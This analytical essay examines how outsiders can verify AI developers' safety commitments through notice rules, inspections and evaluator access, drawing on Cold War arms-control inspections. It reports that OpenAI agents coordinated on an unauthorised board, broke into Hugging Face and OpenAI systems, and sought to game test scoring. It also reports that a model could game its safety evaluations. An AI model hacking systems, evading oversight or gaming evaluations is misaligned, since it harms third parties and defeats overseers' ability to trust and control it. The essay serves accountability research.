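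The Code is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties". The EU's AI Act, which the Code helps developers to follow, applies to Meta anyway. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). California's maximum penalty is much smaller, at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and it would hardly affect the largest developers.

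The two state laws go further than a rule about releases by covering internal use, but their summaries are a poor substitute for advance notice. A developer on the standard schedule could start using a model the day after sending a summary and not have to send another for almost three months. Neither law explicitly requires the summary to name the model or state when internal use began, so a regulator that later learned of a dangerous internal model might be unable to tell whether an earlier summary had covered it.

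New York's version is a little stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended law, the state office must agree to any schedule other than three months, whereas in California the developer only has to communicate its schedule in writing. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Large developers must also file a statement of who they are, who owns them and whom to contact, which would help with confusion like that over the sixth signatory of the Joint Commitment. Registration is already open, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

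The first version of the RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit and banned deployments that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the legislature removed both when it aligned the law with California's. The office gained the power to make rules, including on additional reporting, so New York could in principle require earlier notice without a new law. Cooley also noted in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

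After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. According to The Next Web, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Monitoring helps the developer notice a problem, but outsiders benefit only if the developer must also report what it finds, or at least that the model exists.

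### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. The company had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them.

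The White House promise set no deadline, so a report published three weeks after release was late by any ordinary standard but did not clearly break the promise. A scorecard like that of Wang and colleagues can miss this kind of failure because a yes-or-no point for a report's existence doesn't show whether it arrived in time to be useful.

The "experimental" label would probably help Google less under SB 53, because the law's requirements depend on whether third parties can use the model, not on what the developer calls the release. Google could still argue that it had released the model mainly for evaluation. By contrast, the EU's grace period would allow a delay of roughly the same length if the company sent an interim report and the AI Office accepted that it was acting in good faith.

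In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said that the model was not at the frontier. Outsiders can tell that a report is late by checking dates, but to judge whether a missing report broke a promise, they have to know whether the promise covered the model. In this case, OpenAI decided that itself.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned a safety report that was published on time. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about their compliance. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a safety report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework.

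The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

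OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report had clarified the wording. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

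Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company's clarification of a rule when it appears in the same document that reports the company's compliance. With a few weeks' notice, critics could have raised the question while the safeguards were still undecided, and OpenAI could have amended its framework openly. SB 53 does not require such notice. It lets a developer change its framework and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later.

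### What makes a notice informative

The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published a specific risk rating and a framework listing the duties that came with it. If OpenAI had written that it took "appropriate measures" on cybersecurity, the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to compare with the company's conduct, much as other governments had no troop number to check in the Soviet notice of Zapad-81. Developers, whether honest or not, therefore have a reason to write vaguely.

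Sending a release-day notice takes almost no effort, so a developer that means to break its promises can do it as easily as one that means to keep them. This is particularly true of the basic part of SB 53's report, which covers such things as the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. If 95% of compliers and 90% of cheats published this part on time (the figures are invented), the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, making on-time publication barely better evidence of compliance than a signature.

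A notice is harder to fake if it ties its claims to one identifiable model. A developer can change the model behind a product name, so the notice could include a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file of weights. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. Publishing the hash doesn't reveal the weights, and a regulator with access to the deployed model could later recompute the hash and compare the two. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can make the comparison. But harmless late adjustments also change the hash, so the developer would have to record each one.

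The claims must also be testable later, as in "We will release this model to the public between 1 and 14 March, and we expect it to be rated high for cybersecurity." SB 53 helps a little, because a developer that redacts its report must describe what it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years.

Notice given on release day leaves the recipient no time to act before customers have the model. The Vienna Document's 42-day notice period contains 30 working days, enough for an outside evaluation lasting several weeks or for a government to object. Faegre Drinker notes that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the model had launched. An objection before the launch would have disrupted fewer customers.

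However, armies plan large exercises a year ahead, and AI developers release models much faster than that. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3 in early February 2026 to GPT-5.6 by July, a new version number about every eight weeks, if not faster. With a 42-day notice period, the company would have to announce each model within about two weeks of releasing the one before. The new model might still be in training at that point, and nobody could report its final test results or hash.

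Two notices would work better than one. The first, sent 42 days ahead, would name the model, the planned stage of deployment, a range of dates, the expected level of risk and the tests the developer intends to run. The second, sent at release, would give the results and the hash. Listing the tests in advance also prevents the developer from quietly dropping the ones that go badly. A developer might still send first notices for models it doesn't intend to release, so that it always has one ready when a rival acts. A regulator could spot this by counting how many notices led to a release.

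Earlier notice helps distinguish developers that keep an agreement from those that break it mainly when they are tempted to rush. A company might promise not to cut safety testing short in response to competitors, then release a model ten days after a rival does. The release alone doesn't show whether the company had planned it beforehand or rushed it. If the rule requires more than ten days' notice, the company must either have planned the release before its rival's or break the rule publicly.

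Even perfect notices of releases would not cover models that stay inside the company. An outsider who relied on them would see only part of the activity, like the observers who watched only the Belarusian part of Zapad-2025. Covering internal use requires a different trigger, such as the first day staff outside the training team use the model for their own work. Only the company's records show when that day was, so an outsider who can't read them would find a notice of internal use much harder to check than a notice of release.

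### Objections to early notice

Early notice could reveal commercial plans. A competitor that knows a launch is six weeks away can bring forward its own launch or cut its prices, and the date may move a listed company's share price. The usual solution is to send the notice to a regulator in confidence. The Code already provides for confidential treatment of what developers send to the AI Office, and California restricts access to its internal-use summaries to officials who need to see them.

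Keeping the notice confidential stops rivals from learning the launch date, but requires the public to trust the regulator. A reasonable compromise is to publish the notice after the release, with the date the regulator received it. The launch date is no longer secret by then, and anyone can check whether the notice was early and accurate.

This works less well between states. If the United States and China notified each other of new models, each would be revealing them to the rival it most wants to hide them from. The European precedent offers limited reassurance, because it dealt mainly with exercises by existing forces, and a powerful model in internal use is more like a weapon still in development. Two governments might agree to give notice of general releases, which will soon be public anyway, well before they agree to give notice of internal use.

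A second objection is that a waiting period would delay urgent repairs. If users discover a way to make a model help with a weapon, the developer should not have to wait 42 days to block it. A rule can exempt changes that only tighten safeguards from the waiting period and require same-day notice instead. The Code already works roughly like this. A developer must finish a new risk assessment before releasing a changed model if the change undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risk, which a simple repair usually would not do.

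Developers could use the exemption as Russia used the one for snap exercises, because they would decide for themselves what counts as "urgent" and "only a repair". SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A company could turn one large upgrade into a series of small ones. California will review some of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but not this one. A better exemption would require the developer to keep the old version, so that an evaluator could run both versions on the same tasks and see whether the supposed repair had also made the model more capable.

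The last objection is about cost. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed additions to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 while lobbying for fewer state requirements. The objection is fair when applied to monitoring and security during training, which OpenAI says have caused it great cost and delay. It is much weaker against notice, since a small developer can send a form. Having to wait before deployment could still hurt a small developer that needs revenue quickly, but it may not have to wait at all if it sends the notice while it is still training and testing the model.

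## Observers and inspectors in Europe

A notice is the sender's own account of what it is doing, whether it concerns a military exercise or a new AI model. European states have checked each other's accounts in person in two ways. In observation, the host announces an exercise, invites other states to watch, and prepares what they see. In inspection, another state names a place it is worried about, and the host has to let that state's officers in before it has had much time to prepare.

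The European custom of inviting foreign officers to observe manoeuvres dates from before the First World War, according to Darilek. The Helsinki Final Act left these invitations voluntary, so a host could invite observers to harmless exercises and keep the others closed. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times described ten years of compliance with the Helsinki measures as "spotty to non-existent".

### What Stockholm changed

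From January 1987, a state had to invite observers from every other participant to an exercise with at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 if the troops landed from the sea or by parachute. Western experts expected the Warsaw Pact to announce about 80 exercises a year, of which only 10 to 15 would be large enough for observers. Inspectors could go to the rest, and to places where a state suspected an exercise that nobody had announced. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) contains both procedures:

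| | Observation | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The host, by invitation | Another state, by a request that gives its reasons |
| Warning | The invitation goes out with the notice, normally 42 days ahead | The host replies within 24 hours and admits the team within 36 |
| Visitors | Up to two from each state | One team of up to four, which may split in two |
| Where they go | Where the host's programme takes them | An area the visitors choose, no larger than an army-level exercise needs |
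| How long they stay | While the exercise is above the threshold | Up to 48 hours |
| What they carry | The host's equipment, and their own binoculars if the host approves | Their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones |
| Report | None required | A copy to every participating state |

A state could refuse an inspection only if it had already accepted three that year, or one from the same country. The host could dispute the reasons for a request, but could not delay the visit. It also could not close areas where notifiable exercises might take place, except for certain military installations, which had to be as small as possible. Without this limit, a host could have hidden a division by declaring the surrounding forest a restricted zone.

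The host still kept a good deal of control. Its officers accompanied the inspectors everywhere, and the inspectors had no right to enter defence installations or military vehicles, ships or aircraft.

### Why Moscow called inspection spying

Soviet leaders had resisted such visits for 40 years. According to the Arms Control Association, they rejected a 1946 American plan for unlimited inspection of nuclear facilities, then argued that inspectors could monitor disarmament but not armament. By this argument, foreigners could watch a state destroy some of its weapons but could not inspect the ones it kept.

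In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air. Moscow saw this "Open Skies" plan as an attempt to legitimise espionage, according to Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002) in *Success or Failure*. Kosaka (2026) notes in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* that the same suspicion complicated negotiations on the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called demands for inspection "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence" when the Stockholm talks opened in 1984.

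The suspicion had some basis. After the Second World War, the four powers occupying Germany exchanged military liaison missions, supposedly to improve relations, and Darilek writes that all of them soon used the missions to gather intelligence. Inspection also required the Soviet Union to give up more secrecy than the West. A Soviet attaché could already learn a lot about the British army from newspapers and parliamentary debates, while a British attaché in Moscow had no comparable sources.

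The Soviet Union gave way on inspections in August 1986. On August 19 its chief negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, said it could accept one or two compulsory inspections a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. Ten days later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, came to Stockholm and accepted aerial inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* called his appearance the real breakthrough.

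Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the decision to Mikhail Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Soviet negotiator at the conference, who overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April was decisive. An American official said at the time that Gorbachev wanted broader disarmament talks and could not have them without settling smaller issues like this one. These accounts support the suspicion that the Soviets were open partly because they wanted better relations.

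### Whose aircraft?

The last major argument about inspection was over aircraft. Western states first wanted to use their own, then suggested using aircraft from a neutral country such as Switzerland. Akhromeyev replied that foreign aircraft might carry hidden intelligence equipment, and insisted on Soviet planes and pilots. "It is not the pilots who inspect, but the inspectors," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer West Limited Flyovers of Maneuvers*. Michael Freney, a Washington specialist on the two alliances, compared using Soviet aircraft to playing cards with somebody else's deck. A host that owned the aircraft would control the radio and could cut off inspectors who tried to warn their government of an attack.

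The final text left the choice of aircraft to mutual agreement, so the host could veto any aircraft but its own. In exchange, the inspectors chose the route, height and speed, and one of them could watch the navigation instruments, which made it hard for a pilot to mislead them about where they were. But they had to direct the crew through a host officer and use the host's telecommunications equipment. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator, testified that he still believed neutral aircraft would have been more credible (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 1986).

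Freney's objection matters most if the inspectors' job is to raise an alarm within minutes, because the host could interfere with a radio call. It matters much less if their job is to write a report, because four officers can do that after they go home, using memories and photographs that the host could not interfere with.

### The first inspections

The United States was the first to use the new right. In late summer 1987, American military observers watched Soviet war games near Minsk, now the capital of Belarus, Stars and Stripes (1987) reported. The rules allowed up to four inspectors, who could enter Soviet territory 36 hours after Washington's request and spend two days in the area. One pair could travel by aircraft and another by road. They could return to the same spot as often as they liked and photograph what they saw. They could look at tanks but not climb inside them.

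Allowing the visit to Minsk was a remarkable change for the Soviet Union, which had treated such visits as espionage only three years earlier. But it was an easy test of the procedure, because the Soviet Union was making a show of openness that year. Around the same time, it let members of Congress tour a disputed radar station at Krasnoyarsk and showed foreign visitors its chemical weapons at Shikhany. The visit to Minsk established that the procedure worked when the host was willing, but it is little evidence that the procedure would work otherwise.

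Other states soon followed. In August 1988 four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany, according to the East German news agency ADN's *FRG Inspectors Complete Work* (1988). The rules covered every participating army in the chosen area, so the Soviet forces could not claim exemption as guests. That October a Soviet team inspected an area of southern England, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989).

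Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, considered 18 early inspections. The official reports on all of them suggested that the states involved meant to follow the rules, but there were rumours that the conduct of some visits was not always in the spirit of the agreement. Both could easily be true, because an inspecting government sends its report to every participant, including the host, and may not want a public quarrel over minor obstruction, such as an escort repeatedly taking the wrong road.

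### The attacker's dilemma

Darilek describes a dilemma for an attacker, which must either follow the rules and risk exposure or break them and lose surprise. The strongest argument for inspection is that it makes this dilemma worse. Inspectors may detect preparations that the attacker would leave out of a notice, or force the attacker to weaken those preparations to hide them. Turning the inspectors away would itself warn the victim.

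Inspection works only if inspectors can recognise preparations for an attack. An army about to attack and an army on a large exercise both have tanks in the woods and columns on the road. Some critics argued during the Cold War that an attacker could announce everything properly, sit through several inspections without revealing its intentions, and then attack. Others thought the attacker would run too great a risk of being detected by chance. Inspectors might notice things an exercise has less use for, such as large stocks of live ammunition, but a careful attacker would leave these until last or put them in a building that inspectors may not enter.

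Timing also weakens the dilemma because, as Darilek acknowledges, an attacker may comply until the last moment. The hope was that complying would still hamper its preparations, since an army cannot prepare in the best way if it must announce its movements six weeks ahead and show them to foreigners. This is plausible for an attack that needs months of visible preparation, but much less so if the attacker can use the exemption for snap exercises, as Russia appears to have done before it seized Crimea.

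The other half of the dilemma depends on the attacker needing surprise, and a state much stronger than its victim may not need it. American officials publicly predicted for weeks in early 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. An attacker that doesn't need surprise loses very little by refusing an inspection.

### Refusals with reasons

Even an attacker that needs surprise loses it only if other governments treat its refusal of an inspection as a warning. They may hesitate to do so, because honest states also refuse inspections, and a state that refuses always gives a reason.

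The best-documented example is from May 1999, when NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo and Russia sent inspectors to Macedonia and Albania, where NATO troops were stationed. According to Lachowski and Rotfeld, Russia complained that its team's hosts in Albania had delayed the team's flight and sent it to a different entry point, refused an aerial inspection, and kept the team out of areas where American forces were concentrated. Russia also complained that American commanders had declined to brief the team, and it made similar complaints about access in Macedonia.

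The hosts defended most of these restrictions by saying that the available helicopters did not meet safety standards, that aid flights needed the original entry point, and that the "hostile environment" justified closing some areas. The real American worry was apparently that Russia would pass what it learned to Belgrade. That fear was reasonable for the Apache attack helicopters in Albania, but less so for the forces in Macedonia, which had a humanitarian task. Germany found it unconvincing in Macedonia's case, and German and British commanders there did give the Russians information.

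Russia also claimed that NATO had more than 13,000 troops in Macedonia, enough to require an invitation to observers. Macedonia said it would invite them later, and Russian observers visited in July, after the bombing had ended. The hosts had legitimate reasons for secrecy, but that secrecy also made a possible violation harder to establish. An outsider could not have told from the refusal alone whether the hosts were protecting legitimate secrets or hiding a violation.

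States have also cited poverty and disorganisation as excuses for refusing inspections. In March 2000 Uzbekistan turned down an American inspection, first because of "organizational issues" and then because a military exercise had taken up its resources. In August it turned down another, citing money, technical problems and an Italian inspection ten days before. Tajikistan refused a Spanish team that October. Lachowski and Rotfeld think some former Soviet republics simply lacked the experience and funds to do everything the rules required. They are probably right, but an ongoing exercise is a poor excuse for refusing inspectors, who come to observe exercises.

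A government that receives an excuse can test it by offering to remove the obstacle, for example by paying the host's costs, bringing its own vehicles, lending a helicopter or proposing a date the following week. A host that is only short of money should accept, so a new excuse suggests that it has something to hide. The Stockholm rules helped a little, because an inspection prevented by circumstances beyond anyone's control did not count towards the quota, and the requesting state could ask again. But repeated offers and requests take time, and an attacker may need only a few weeks. Russia refused a Latvian inspection in January 2022, about a month before it invaded Ukraine.

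### Russia and Ukraine in 2014

By the spring of 2014 Russia had taken Crimea and had an estimated 40,000 troops near Ukraine's eastern border. It had announced none of them in advance under the Vienna Document. Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* describes what other states could check.

In early March, 56 unarmed military and civilian personnel from 30 states went to Ukraine under a provision that lets a state host visits to dispel concerns about unusual military activity. They worked along the border but could not enter Crimea, because Kyiv had invited them and no longer controlled the territory. The refusal at Crimea's boundary was also a warning of the kind Darilek's dilemma relies on, but it came when Russian forces already held the peninsula.

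In 2014, other states were allowed three inspections inside Russia and two evaluation visits to check the yearly information on its forces. Hansard's *Armament sites* records that an evaluation visit goes to a unit at its base and lasts no more than 12 hours within one working day. Before troops gathered near Ukraine, Latvia and Switzerland had each used an inspection on large Russian exercises in the country's north-west, and both evaluation visits had also been used. Ukraine used the one remaining inspection to look at the Belgorod and Kursk regions.

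Ynet carried a Reuters report in which Sergei Ryzhkov, the head of Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre, said a planned inspection would be the last on Russian territory that year because the quotas were used up. Russia was within its rights. Nothing suggests that it held the north-western exercises to use up the quota, but a state could do this deliberately. It could stage a conspicuous exercise in January, wait for worried neighbours to use the quota inspecting it, and face no more quota inspections for the rest of the year. A friendly government could help by taking one of the three inspections in the quota.

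Russia could have invited more inspectors, since the quota limits what a host must accept, not what it may offer. Darilek had suggested years before that waiving the quota in a crisis would itself build confidence. If Russia had not been massing troops, a fourth and fifth visit would have been an easy way to embarrass those who accused it daily of doing so. Brookings saw no sign that Russia was interested. This is modest evidence against Russia, because governments with nothing to hide also dislike extra inspectors, but it seems more informative than anything Russia did under compulsion.

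Other states can also ask as many questions as they like. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) requires a state to explain an unusual military activity within 48 hours of a request, and to attend a meeting within another 48 hours if the requesting state is not satisfied with the answer. This puts the state's explanation on the record, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

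### What a clean report proves

Russia cited the visits as evidence of its innocence. On 16 April the deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said foreign inspectors had made eight inspections in the past month, seven of them near the Ukrainian border, and denied that Russia was massing troops there. TASS reported the interview in *Foreign observers carry out 8 inspections in Russia’s territory* (2014). Moscow also said the inspectors had found no violations.

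Antonov's total of eight exceeds the quota of three because it combines visits under the Vienna Document with flights under the Open Skies Treaty, a separate agreement that allows states to photograph each other from the air. According to Brookings, only one Vienna Document inspection went to the border area, so most of the seven were presumably flights.

Even if none of the visitors reported a violation, there could still have been a build-up. The Ukrainian inspectors saw parts of two regions for at most 48 hours. Russian troops could have been in Bryansk, Voronezh or Rostov, which also border Ukraine, or could have arrived in Belgorod the following week. A build-up also might not break the rules. On Russia's reading of them, 40,000 troops in separate camps under separate commanders might not count as a notifiable activity, so an inspector could see thousands of soldiers and have no violation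 to report.

Even when every visit goes well, three 48-hour inspections total only 144 hours, or 1.6% of a year, and each covers only a small part of a country as large as Russia.

Some invented figures show how much depends on going to the right place. Suppose a cheating state holds one secret exercise a year, lasting 14 days, in one of ten training areas. Inspectors who pick an area and a date at random have a chance of finding it of

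1/10 × 14/365 ≈ 0.4%

per visit, or a little over 1% for all three. A cheat would therefore receive three clean reports about 99% of the time, almost as often as an honest state. An observer who began with a 50% belief in compliance should end at 50.3%.

Now suppose that satellite photographs have shown where and when to look, and that inspectors who go there have an 80% chance of recognising the exercise. A cheat gets a clean report only 20% of the time, and the same observer's belief should rise from 50% to about 83%. (The photographs would first have lowered it, of course, or nobody would have asked for the visit.)

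Inspection is therefore a good way to test a definite suspicion and a very poor way to search for cheating. Three visits a year gave an attacker little reason to fear random detection, contrary to Cold War hopes. The Stockholm rules are suited to testing suspicions, since a state requests an inspection where it doubts compliance, and the text accepts a role for "national technical means", the diplomats' term for satellites and other methods a state can use without the host's help. States without satellites have to guess where to inspect or rely on allies to tell them.

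### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which revived Eisenhower's idea, gave such states another source. Its members signed it in 1992, and it came into force in 2002. Each could make an agreed number of unarmed flights over the others' territory, with cameras whose resolution the treaty limited so that the images would not reveal too much. Satellites took sharper pictures, but few members had them, and governments rarely publish images from their best satellites. Treaty images were available to every member, and officers of the observed state were on board when they were taken, so it was hard for that state to call them forgeries.

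In March 2014 Sweden, the United States and Romania made Open Skies flights over Ukraine. On 20 March Ukraine flew over Russia, as did a joint American and German mission. Russia allowed these flights while it was stretching or ignoring other rules, and Anthony counts Open Skies among the few areas where contact between Russia and the West continued that year more or less as before.

Russia did restrict some routes. It barred flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. The treaty forbids flights that close to a country outside it, and Russia, unlike nearly every other state, recognises the two regions as countries. From 2014 it also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a longer flight had disrupted civil aviation. The United States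 called both restrictions violations and later limited Russian flights over Hawaii in response. Each restriction came with a somewhat plausible reason, as the refusals of 1999 and 2000 had, and the Kaliningrad limit made it harder to photograph a place that NATO particularly wanted to see.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share their images with the United States, did not get the assurance it wanted, and left in December 2021. Treaty aircraft therefore could not fly over Russia during the last two months of its build-up against Ukraine.

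## Outside access to evaluate AI models

Most outsiders who test AI models are invited by the developer, as foreign officers were invited to announced military exercises in Europe. A company can therefore truthfully say that independent experts tested its model even if it chose the experts, the version they tested and how long they had. The closest equivalent to a right of inspection is the EU AI Office's power to obtain access to models, which it has had only since August 2026.

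### What a developer can grant or withhold

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. Anyone relying on the results should also ask who controls what the testers may publish.

With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer does. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and alter everything inside the model. Testers with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, because those who can only ask questions will try a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

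Testers also need access to the model both with its safeguards, to measure how well they work, and without them, to measure the danger if somebody defeats them. If testers ask the public version how to grow a dangerous virus and it refuses, they learn that the safeguards worked on that question, but not whether the model could have answered it without them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read all of it have a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. Training records and staff interviews help testers work out what the model may have learned and which faults the company already knows about.

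The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

Two imaginary developers show how much these choices matter:

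| What the testers get | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The public product, with safeguards | The version due for release, with and without safeguards |
| Start | Three days after release | Six weeks before release |
| Duration | 5 working days | 20 working days |
| Written reasoning | A summary | All of it |
| Records and staff | None | Internal test results, incident reports and interviews |
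| Publication | The company approves the text | The testers publish, leaving out trade secrets |

Both companies could advertise independent tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In an invented example, a harmless model passes 95% of the time at either company, while a dangerous model passes 70% of the time under A's conditions and 20% under B's. An observer who was initially 50% confident that the model was harmless should be about 58% confident after a pass at A and about 83% confident after a pass at B. If the announcement leaves out the test conditions, the observer cannot tell which figure to use.

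Charnock and colleagues propose three standard access levels, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. If a company published the level it gave evaluators, outsiders would learn more than they would from a description of the evaluation as "independent". But the levels don't cover publication rights, so a company could grant the highest one and still suppress the result.

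### The record of government and independent testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government says that the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. Protection varied between companies, but the testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested, so a company's announcement that the institute tested its model does not mean that the safeguards held. The UK government also reports that the time testers needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

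In the United States, testing before release is voluntary. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June 2026 under a framework that gives officials access before release. The model became generally available on 9 July.

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 15 reports on models and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to evaluate them. Of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment, only OpenAI and Anthropic have models on the list, although METR has also worked with Google DeepMind and Meta on pilot risk assessments.

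A "partnership" with an outside evaluator can involve different terms. METR (2026) reported on the day of the government's clearance that, for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had provided the final model, a copy without safeguards, the model's complete written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's risks. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. This is much closer to Developer B than to Developer A, except on publication, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

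Charnock and colleagues note that, in an earlier evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance reveals little confidential information, but the testers have to take the company's word for it.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' complete reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board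 the agents had used, and they spoke to nine researchers. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated test would score them.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans for repairs. METR could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

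At first, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company that selects the transcripts itself could leave out the worst ones. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a much simpler search, some of which METR already had. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

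Other investigators could use this method, which tests one set of records against another. OpenAI supplied both sets, but to hide an agent it would have had to remove the agent's traces from both. The method does not protect against records altered before anyone copied them. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

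METR also depended on OpenAI to read the evidence. The transcripts were so long that METR gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free credit for this. METR found that the copies made errors and tended to side with the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they lied. It also says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. An investigator's access therefore has to include enough computing power, preferably with a choice of models from different companies.

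OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

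METR's proposal for investigating such incidents calls for more access than OpenAI gave it. The Decoder reports that outside investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In September 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate incidents in which a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the open internet. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for similar behaviour that Anthropic missed, and it permits employees to share confidential information. As written, these terms are better than OpenAI's.

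### How testers know they have the right model

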